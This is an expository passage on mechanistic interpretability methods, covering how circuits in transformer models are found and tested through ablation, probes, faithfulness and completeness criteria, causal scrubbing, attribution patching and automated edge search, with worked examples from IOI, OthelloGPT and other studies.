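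The attention patterns were sensible at first sight. Of the 200 heads in layer 0 across the 50 models, 198 attended more to prime positions than to composite ones. The traces at prime positions determine all the others (the sixth, for example, is the second times the third), so this is where one would want a head to look. Among the primes, though, attention was a poor guide. Konda copied the activation at one position from a rank-0 curve into the run on a rank-1 curve, and measured how much of the gap in logit difference this closed:

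| Position | Attention weight in one layer-0 head | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | below 0.01 | 0.034 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 0.101 | below 0.01 |

The attention column covers a single head, and another head may attend to 31. The patching effect averages positive and negative changes over 200 pairs of curves, so a position that the model uses can score near zero if the changes cancel. The mismatch between the two is a good reason not to rank the primes by attention, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores position 11.

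The neurons give some grounds for that caution. Konda fitted the input of each important neuron in the layer-1 MLP as a weighted sum of the traces $a_p$ at prime positions. In three of the top five neurons, the weights closely followed the *Mestre–Nagao sum*, a formula that number theorists already used to estimate rank:

$$S(E, B) = \frac{1}{\log B} \sum_{p < B} \frac{a_p \log p}{p}$$

The sum leaves out a few exceptional primes for each curve. For large *B* it should be near ½ for rank 0 and near −½ for rank 1. The best neuron's learned weights had a correlation of 0.952 with the formula's. Its nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, so the neuron is active for most rank-0 curves and outputs zero for most rank-1 curves. But the formula gives the trace at 11 about twice the weight of the trace at 31, the reverse of the patching result. Cancellation in the average could explain why Konda's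 two kinds of evidence conflict here.

The probe results also need careful interpretation. A linear probe on 20 of the layer's 512 neurons separated the ranks with an AUC of 0.992. The model's own readout weights gave only 0.956, which Konda describes as a suboptimal readout of the same neurons. But the procedure chose the neurons for the second score by the size of their readout weights, and the ten largest weights all belong to neurons outside the probe's 20, so the two sets share at most half their neurons.

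So the 20 neurons are sufficient for a probe, which is a weaker claim than saying they are sufficient for the model. Mean-ablating the other 492 neurons while keeping the model's readout unchanged would test the stronger claim.

### A neuron reading that failed in OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. When a player places a disc, any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs is flipped. Linear probes on the residual stream can detect whether a square is empty, holds the current player's disc or holds the opponent's, and whether its disc has just flipped. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) proposed that the model computes the board state with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

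A student tested one version of this idea in a bachelor's project written up in 2025. Most heads attended mainly to one player's moves, with nearly the same pattern in every game. The student suggested that these heads copy each disc's colour from recent moves, and that the MLPs then correct the colours of discs that have just flipped. A simplified version of the attention layers, based on this suggestion, agreed with the real ones on 82% of occupied squares.

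The evidence for the MLPs also looked good. In one game, a single neuron in layer 1 accounted for the layer marking the disc on square D3 as flipped. Its input weights matched the probe directions for a line of discs running through D3. The student used examples like this to define a set of rules, each specifying the disc at the end of a line, the direction, and the number of discs to flip. The student counted a neuron as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied.

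If this interpretation was right, these neurons should be enough to flip the discs. For each move, the student worked out which rules applied, mean-ablated all neurons except those for these rules, and used the probe to check whether the same discs still flipped. In most layers, keeping these neurons worked no better than ablating all of them. It worked better only in later layers, where so many neurons counted as following a rule that the ablation left many in place.

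The student had examined only two flips closely before running the large test, used a loose threshold, and couldn't rule out a bug, so the failure is mild evidence against this particular set of rules. The test also checked only whether the chosen neurons were sufficient. They might still contribute to flipping discs, and ablating only those neurons would show whether they do.

Other neurons in the same model passed a stricter test. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The team then picked a pattern of discs that makes a given square a legal move, and zero-ablated the neurons whose trees matched that pattern. Over the 48 squares outside the central block, the square's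 logit fell by 1.85 when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.68 when a different pattern did.

Singh and colleagues report a five- to tenfold difference, but that holds only for their counts of large drops in probability. Measured in logits, the difference is less than threefold. After the matching neurons were removed, the square still kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of cases, so other mechanisms must support the same moves. These neurons detect legal moves rather than flips, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

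### When the stages disagree

| What the stages find | What to conclude | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a component lowers the score, but its attention pattern or neurons suggest no role | The task depends on the component, perhaps for something that every task needs, or through later components | Ablate it on other tasks, compare zero with mean ablation, and use path patching to find which components use its output |
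| A head has a clear attention pattern, but ablating it changes nothing | The pattern is a hypothesis without support; the head may have a substitute, or nothing may use its output | Check the logit difference as well as accuracy, change the reference distribution, and ablate the head together with others that could replace it |
| A probe succeeds at a layer, but ablating the layer changes nothing | The information is readable there, but the task doesn't need this layer to supply it | Probe the layer's input, ablate neighbouring layers together, and patch in activations from a prompt where the property differs |

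MLP 8 in the greater-than circuit is an example of the first disagreement, which path patching resolved. Some cases have a more ordinary explanation. Li and Subramani looked at three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks. One was an attention sink, so there is little reason to look for a separate role in each task. Another divided its attention between the first token and the rest of the prompt, and on three multiple-choice tasks it attended to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads did. That head may have a general role and a more specific one.

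The most useful data on the second disagreement come from *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026). Xu selected heads by attention pattern in three models with about a billion active parameters each, then mean-ablated them. In Pythia 1B, ablating five heads with the name mover pattern raised accuracy on IOI by 7 points, while ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33 points. Ablating both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and took the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so ablating the first group reduced accuracy only when the second was also ablated.

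Accuracy can miss an effect of ablation. On the greater-than task, Xu ablated the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the last position to the start year. Accuracy fell by 69 points in Pythia 1B but by only 0.6 points in OLMo 1B, even though the difference between the average logits of later and earlier years in OLMo fell by 1.98, from about 5. Xu also computed the means used for ablation over the task prompts themselves, which can hide part of an effect.

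A head with a clear attention pattern can even make the model worse at the task. In another of Xu's tasks, the prompt gives the home cities of two people and the model must recall one of them. Ablating the five heads in Pythia 1B that best fitted the expected pattern raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the city. Xu recommends ablating every selected head individually as well as in a group, because a group can include both helpful and harmful heads.

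However, individual ablations can't replace the group test. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu zero-ablated four heads one at a time, and accuracy fell from 84% to between 60% and 83%. Ablating all four together reduced it to 15%, a loss nearly twice the sum of the separate losses.

The third disagreement often arises in layers after the model has settled on an answer. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, had a Llama 3 model choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ____ to run this morning". At the last token, probes on most heads after layer 11 predicted the answer accurately, but patching the attention outputs of the highest layers didn't switch the answer. Bhattacharyya and Wein think the middle layers determine the answer and later layers pass it on, in which case the later probes read a decision that already exists.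 Patching the MLPs one layer at a time also did very little, but several MLPs could still contribute to the answer together.

A probe and the model's output can also depend on different parts of the same network. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which features in Llama-3.2-1B feed a probe and which feed the logits, for four concepts including sentiment and truthfulness. Ablating the features that fed only the probe never changed the model's answer, while ablating those that fed only the logits always did.

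A null result is weaker evidence if the researchers removed only the probe's direction and not the whole layer, because the property may remain readable in other directions. In the bracket-matching experiments in *Refit the Probe* (2026), producing the full effect in some early layers of Mamba, a non-transformer model, required removing several directions.

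## How is the finished circuit tested as a whole?

Ablation, attention patterns and probes leave researchers with a list of components and an account of what each one does. Even if every component on the list is necessary, the list may be too short to do the task. Suppose a score depends on three heads:

$$\text{score} = 4a \cdot \min(1,\; b + c)$$

A, B and C each equal 1 while the corresponding head works and 0 once researchers ablate it. Ablating A takes the score from 4 to 0. Ablating B or C alone changes nothing, because either one is enough without the other. Researchers who ablate one head at a time therefore find only A, but the score is 0 when A works and B and C are both ablated.

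To test whether the listed components are sufficient, researchers keep them, ablate everything else, and measure how well the model still does the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for such a test. They write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when they mean-ablate every attention head outside the circuit *C*, and $F(M)$ for the average in the full model. Faithfulness compares the two:

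$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

On IOI, the full model scored 3.56 and the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short, so the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. In the example above, A and B together score 4, just like the full model, but the model also contains C. *Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay close after researchers remove the same components *K* from both:

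$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

If *K* contains only B, the circuit is left with A and scores 0, while the model still has A and C and scores 4. The incompleteness is 4, which shows that the circuit is missing a head.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, then each class of heads (such as all the name movers), then subsets from a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible. The incompleteness was small for the random subsets and the classes, but it reached 3.09 in the greedy search, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. One of the greedy search's subsets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because these subsets mixed heads from several classes, they revealed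 little about what the circuit was missing.

*Minimality* guards against the opposite fault, a circuit padded with components that do nothing. For each component *v*, researchers look for some set *K* whose removal makes *v* matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K$$

In the example, C passes because removing it after B takes the score from 4 to 0. All 26 heads in the IOI circuit passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the full logit difference. The two weakest heads each moved the score from 0.45 to 0.41. Because the test uses the absolute change in score, a head can also pass for the wrong reason. Removing the third name mover after the other two raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

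Other published circuits contain more unnecessary edges. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies statistical tests to six circuits from the literature. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test, but removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits hardly changed how well they approximated the model.

To test whether the criteria could distinguish a better circuit from a worse one, Wang and colleagues built a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. The negative name movers help explain this, because removing both of them from the larger circuit raised its score to 4.07, well above the full model's. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, while the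 larger circuit passed them. Both circuits failed the greedy search test about equally badly.

### The MLPs that stayed switched on

All of these tests ablated only attention heads and left the 12 MLP layers intact, so the 87% reflects the 26 heads and all the MLPs together. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every MLP except the first, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit. Ablating the first MLP alone had a similar effect.

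The indirect object identification (IOI) analysis concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, and IOI requires moving a name to the end of the sentence. This is a reasonable place to start, but the MLPs still can't be ignored, because a head may depend on an MLP to put the information into a form it can use. The result supports the claim that these heads move most of the information, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining computation the MLPs do.

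### Predicting a failure

A circuit should also help researchers predict what the model will do on unfamiliar sentences. The IOI circuit finds the repeated name and reduces the name movers' attention to it, so repeating the correct name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John gives something to Mary. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the errors.

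This is stronger evidence for the general account of how the model chooses a name than for the particular list of heads. Any account based on detecting repetition leads to the same prediction, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Six choices behind every score

The 87% also depends on how the researchers ran the test. Miller and colleagues identify six choices that define an ablation test:

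| Choice | Main options | Wang and colleagues' IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features | Heads |
| Type of part | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, another prompt's value, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit doesn't use | Only those the circuit doesn't use |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a damaged one | Damage |
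| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. The IOI circuit is a set of edges, but "Interpretability in the Wild" tested it by ablating nodes. A previous-token head in the circuit could still send its output directly to a name mover, even though the circuit has no edge between them.

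Researchers can test whether a circuit is enough to produce the behavior by ablating everything outside it during a normal run, or by running an altered prompt and restoring only the circuit's activations. Success in the second test is weaker evidence that the circuit works alone, because the restored signal can also travel through components outside the circuit.

Miller and colleagues varied the IOI test and recalculated the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovered:

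- **Edges instead of nodes.** The score rose substantially. With edges at the specified token positions, which best matches the circuit as claimed, the median was well over 100%.
- **Values from single prompts instead of means.** The score fell, though the fall was statistically clear only for nodes.
- **All token positions.** Ablating at every position, rather than sparing those the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
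- **Name order.** The score was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.
- **Size of the reference sample.** The score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. The original test used about seven per template.
- **Order of averaging.** Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score than dividing one average by the other.

A circuit that scores over 100% is also unfaithful, because it favors the correct name more strongly than the model does.

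The order of averaging and dividing can alone change the score. Suppose the model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 86%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 67% and 200%, which average 133%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single procedure. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Those extremes mean little, because the percentage becomes very large whenever the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The spread in the middle half is more worrying, because an average near 100% can come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others.

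A circuit for factual recall was even more sensitive. Nanda and colleagues had studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues used values from other prompts, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%, far below its score with mean ablation. The replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so it pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The original work aimed to locate where recall happens, not to find a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

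### A model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues tested whether these disagreements would disappear if researchers knew the true circuit. They used a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a model's weights. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". Its one active attention head uses the output of the first MLP and the token positions, which it reads directly from the input.

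Whether that direct connection belongs to the circuit depends on how it is ablated. Zero ablation removes the position information and breaks the model, so the connection seems essential. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another prompt has no effect, because the third token has the same position in every prompt. Both results are correct, even though they give different circuits for the same prompts.

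Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to evaluate three automated methods for finding circuits. They used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct reference, although the methods used or approximated replacing activations with those from other prompts. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the methods' type of ablation and made all three methods search over edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

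They conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. A set of prompts has no single best circuit until researchers also specify the ablation and the score. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that for granted.

The advice on mean ablation applies to means taken over IOI-style sentences. Ablating with a mean over ordinary web text would remove most of the signal that a name comes next, much as zero ablation does.

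The conclusion also fits some of the six choices better than others. Zeroing position information and preserving it correspond to different questions, but the question stays the same whether the mean is taken over seven prompts or a hundred. A score that changes with the sample size mostly reflects a poor estimate of the mean. Some options are also better than others once the claim is precise. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who specify a circuit by edges and positions should test it by edges and positions. A researcher can therefore dismiss some of the conflicting scores, but only after stating exactly what the circuit is supposed to do.

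### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

An average score can also hide a systematic failure. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) split prompts into those a model answers correctly and those it gets wrong, and measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the model in each group.

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI sentences. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit's normalised faithfulness score, 0.956 out of 1, did not reflect this failure. Three circuits from automated methods reproduced 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors, although those methods are designed to match the model's whole output distribution and don't reward correct answers.

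With only two names to choose from, a circuit that always picked the correct one would agree with GPT-2 small on 100% of the model's successes and 0% of its errors. The IOI circuit comes close to this pattern, so it is a better description of how to solve the task than of what GPT-2 small does.

Circuits might reproduce errors less often than correct answers because the model was nearly undecided when it made the errors, so that any small disturbance flips the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. On a set of science questions, this removed the gap for one Llama circuit. The circuit reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of those with narrow margins and 54.9% of the errors. For every IOI circuit in the main comparison, some gap remained after matching.

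Raising the weight on errors to half of the total during the search let one automated method reproduce 37.0% of IOI errors instead of 9.3%, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Zhang and colleagues got better results with a more targeted repair. They started from the 26-head circuit and searched for other heads, each at a particular position, that would restore the model's errors. They added 63 of these head-position pairs and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. The circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Adding random pairs with the same structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors, and shifting the logits towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, so the improvement came mostly from which heads they added.

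The original circuit lacked, among other things, information about the object in the sentence. In "gave a bone to", for example, the added heads read something from "bone" that changed which name the later heads attended to. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The three-step IOI algorithm doesn't use the object, so a circuit built around it could hardly account for these mistakes.

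A circuit can reproduce a model's errors about as often as its correct answers. On the Python documentation task, one automated circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, though it was a mediocre match overall.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can pass the same tests but contain different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues examined whether such differences point to different mechanisms. In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five words again. The model should then output the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. An automated search deleted any edge whose replacement changed the output by less than a threshold.

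In Pythia 1.4B, the largest of the five models, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable, which could suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently.

To test that, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the others:

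$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

Specialised edges would give a value near 0. The actual values ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the models, so edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model but the smallest.

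Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the computation is the same, so the team also copied internal activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

They also built a case in which the mechanisms really differed. A small transformer either copied a token from the prompt or gave a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first token. In six trained models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall relied on MLPs. Transfer efficiency between copying and recall was −0.06, so the test can detect a real difference.

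These results concern edges between whole components, so different bands might still use different token positions, or different features inside the same component. The transfer test could also miss advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar transfer values, from 0.94 to 0.99.

In the same study, keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, instead of only the edges that the search had selected, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. On IOI, however, the test by nodes gave the lower score. Testing by nodes can therefore overstate or understate how well a circuit's selected edges perform, and researchers can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment.

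### Consistent or specific

Li and Subramani measured whether the same parts recur from prompt to prompt. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used gradients to estimate every component's effect and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit *S* contained the components that appeared in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to *S*:

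$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They repeated this with individual MLP neurons in place of whole components. The specificity gap is the difference, described earlier, between the damage from ablating a task's own circuit and the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. The table gives the results for two ways of estimating effects:

| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
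|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 and 5.4 | 29.4 and 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to the task, while circuits of neurons were specific but hardly consistent. High consistency is therefore weaker evidence for a circuit than it seems, because MLP layers that every task needs will appear in the circuit for every prompt, whether or not they explain the task.

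Low reuse is ambiguous too, because the model may still solve each prompt in much the same way. Reuse measures only which neurons the method selects, and Bayat Makou and colleagues' results show that a search can select different parts of the same mechanism.

The circuits depended heavily on the estimation method. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). Under one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and found nearly the same trade-off as with neurons. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required several steps or a long answer.

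### Causal scrubbing

These scores don't depend on what researchers believe the components do. If Wang and colleagues had mislabelled all 26 heads, their circuit would still have scored 87%. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to test both the list of components and the explanation of what they do.

The idea behind Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is that an explanation implies which activations one can swap without changing the model's behaviour. In outline, the test works like this:

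1. State what information each component in the circuit carries, and treat everything outside the circuit as irrelevant.
2. Replace each circuit component's activation with its activation on a random prompt that agrees on that information.
3. Replace activations outside the circuit with those from any random prompt.
4. Compare the score with that of the intact model.

If a component supposedly detects only whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 18 with its activation on 4 should not lower the model's performance. If performance drops, the component carries other information that the model uses.

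One of the IOI experiments described earlier shows how this can catch a mistake that the faithfulness test misses. Suppose researchers claimed that the four heads steering the name movers pass on only the position of the first "John". Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a sentence with other names in the same positions should then leave the logit difference unchanged, but when Wang and colleagues did this, it fell by nearly a third. The ordinary faithfulness test leaves these heads' activations in place, so its score would have been the same whatever the researchers claimed the heads pass on.

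The full test is also stricter because it treats every path from input to output as separate, so one component can receive different replacement prompts on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues say often makes the approach impractical. Redwood Research applied it to induction in a small language model and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

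*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on artificial networks whose structure is known. Correct explanations passed, and the method could measure how wrong others were, but some false ones also passed when their errors cancelled out. For example, if the intact model has losses of 1 and 3 on two inputs and the swaps change them to 3 and 1, the average loss is still 2. Comparing the outputs on each input would reveal the change.

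The result also depends on how detailed the explanation is. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that sorts a list by merge sort, while the researcher believes it uses quicksort, which gives the same result by different steps. If the explanation assigns the steps of quicksort to separate components, the swaps will disrupt the model's sorting and expose the error, but an explanation that treats sorting as one component will pass the test.

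## Does the method carry over to large models?

Most of the circuits described so far come from GPT-2 small or other models with at most about 8 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in 2023, but only on multiple-choice questions. Each of the three stages gets harder for different reasons as models grow.

### What grows with size

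The table compares GPT-2 small with Qwen3-32B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP of 25,600 neurons.

| | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 4,096 |
| Runs to ablate every head and MLP once | 156 | 4,160 |
| The same at each position of a 14-token prompt | 2,184 | 58,240 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 1,638,400 |
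| Pairs of heads in which one can feed the other | 9,504 | 8,257,536 |

Each run also takes more computation, because Qwen3-32B has about 265 times as many parameters. A full sweep of its components therefore takes roughly 7,000 times as much computation. A well-funded laboratory can do that, but testing single neurons on long prompts is much harder. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla for one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

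The second stage takes a person's time. The IOI circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's heads, and the same share of Qwen3-32B would be about 740 heads. Each head's attention pattern also grows with the length of the text, from 105 weights for a 14-token sentence to about 500,000 for a 1,000-token document.

Testing 20 properties in every MLP layer takes 1,280 probes in a 64-layer model, compared with 240 in a 12-layer model, but probes take little compute to train. Choosing the properties is harder, because a probe can only find a property that someone thought to test. A researcher can list most of the plausible properties for IOI in an afternoon, but nobody can write such a list with any confidence for a model that is debugging a large program.

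### Estimating ablation effects from gradients

*Attribution patching* replaces the thousands of ablation runs with a linear estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents it for activations from a second prompt, but it works for averages too. In the notation used earlier for mean ablation, the estimated effect of component *c* on prompt *x* is

$$\hat\Delta_c(x) = \big(a_c(x) - \mu_c\big)\cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{a_c = a_c(x)}$$

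The gradient measures how fast the score changes as the activation changes, and the formula assumes this rate stays constant up to the replacement value. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. If the replacement values come from a second prompt, the procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is about as much compute as four forward passes. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

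Nanda found that the estimates were decent for small pieces of the model, such as the output of one head, but bad for the whole residual stream, where a replacement changes much more at once.

The estimate also fails when the model's response is flat near the original activation but steep further away. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and its score for "Mary" is 8 higher than its score for the other. "Mary" then gets a weight of 0.9997. If a replacement key changes the difference from 8 to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the weight's slope at a difference of 8 is about 0.0003, so the linear estimate of the drop over a change of 10 is 0.003.

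Kramár and colleagues fix this case by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. On one set of prompts in Pythia-12B, this change accounted for most of the improvement in finding important attention nodes that the original method had missed. *Integrated gradients* also helps, by averaging the gradient over several points between the original activation and its replacement. In the example, averaging the slopes at 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 gives an estimated drop of 0.75, much closer to the actual drop of 0.88.

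Errors can also arise when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a head adds 2.0 to the score directly and takes away 1.8 through later components, its total effect is 0.2. Overestimating the indirect part by only 10% shrinks the estimated total to 0.02. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. This disrupts the cancellation but requires an extra backward pass for every layer.

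Redundancy remains a problem. In the earlier example, where the score is min(4, *a* + *b*) and *a* = *b* = 3, ablating one head lowers the score by 1. Attribution patching would miss even this partial effect because the gradient there is zero.

Nanda and Kramár et al. therefore both use the estimates to decide which components to actually patch. Patching the top-ranked components rules out those that only looked important. Components that the estimates missed are harder to find, so Kramár et al. also patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

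### Searching for connections automatically

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit's edges. Their algorithm starts with the whole model and works backwards from the logits. At each component, it replaces the incoming connections one at a time with their values from another prompt. If a replacement changes the output distribution by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes that connection.

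This search treats redundant parts differently from a one-at-a-time sweep because its deletions accumulate. With min(4, *a* + *b*) and *a* = *b* = 4, a sweep finds neither head. The search deletes whichever connection it tries first and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit is enough to do the task but is incomplete, and the search order determines which head it contains.

Testing every edge separately is too slow for large models. *Edge attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Other methods train a mask over all the edges together, which can account for interactions between them but needs a lot of memory.

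Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They used four open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, and a small model that they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and calculated

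$$f(C) = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(C)$ is the circuit's score, $s(M)$ is the full model's and $s(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model has *f* = 1. The table gives the area between *f* and 1 across the ten sizes, so lower is better. "Matched prompt" means the replacement values came from a prompt paired with the original one.

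| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Object colours, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge, matched prompt | 0.02 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Edge attribution, mean | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Edge attribution, matched prompt | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients over the inputs | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
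| Attribution for whole nodes, matched prompt | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average, though not on the hard science questions. Even where exact patching could run, it was not always the most accurate method. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49, against 0.16 for the plain gradient estimate (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because exact patching used a smaller sample of prompts, and because measuring edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of removing many at once.

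Mean ablation did worse than matched prompts here, but the comparison favours matched prompts because the evaluation also used them to replace everything outside the circuit. In the model with the known circuit, plain edge attribution identified the true edges slightly better with means (an AUC of 0.78) than with matched prompts (0.73). This result comes from one small model, but it is a reason not to abandon mean ablation based on the main ranking.

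Circuits made of whole nodes did badly partly because of the scoring. Including a node (an attention head or an MLP) counts as including all its outgoing edges, so a circuit selected by node can never be as sparse as one selected by edge.

### Learned features instead of chosen properties

A *transcoder* is a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has many more hidden units than the MLP and is trained so that most of them are zero on any one input. Researchers call these units features and interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it most, so they don't have to decide in advance what to probe for.

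In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell}\;\sum_{f} a_f^{k}\, d_f^{\,k \to \ell}$$

Here $a_f^k$ is the activation of feature *f* in layer *k*, and $d_f^{k \to \ell}$ is the vector it adds in layer $\ell$. For a single prompt, researchers can draw an *attribution graph*, whose edges estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logits. The graph also contains error nodes for whatever the transcoder does not reproduce.

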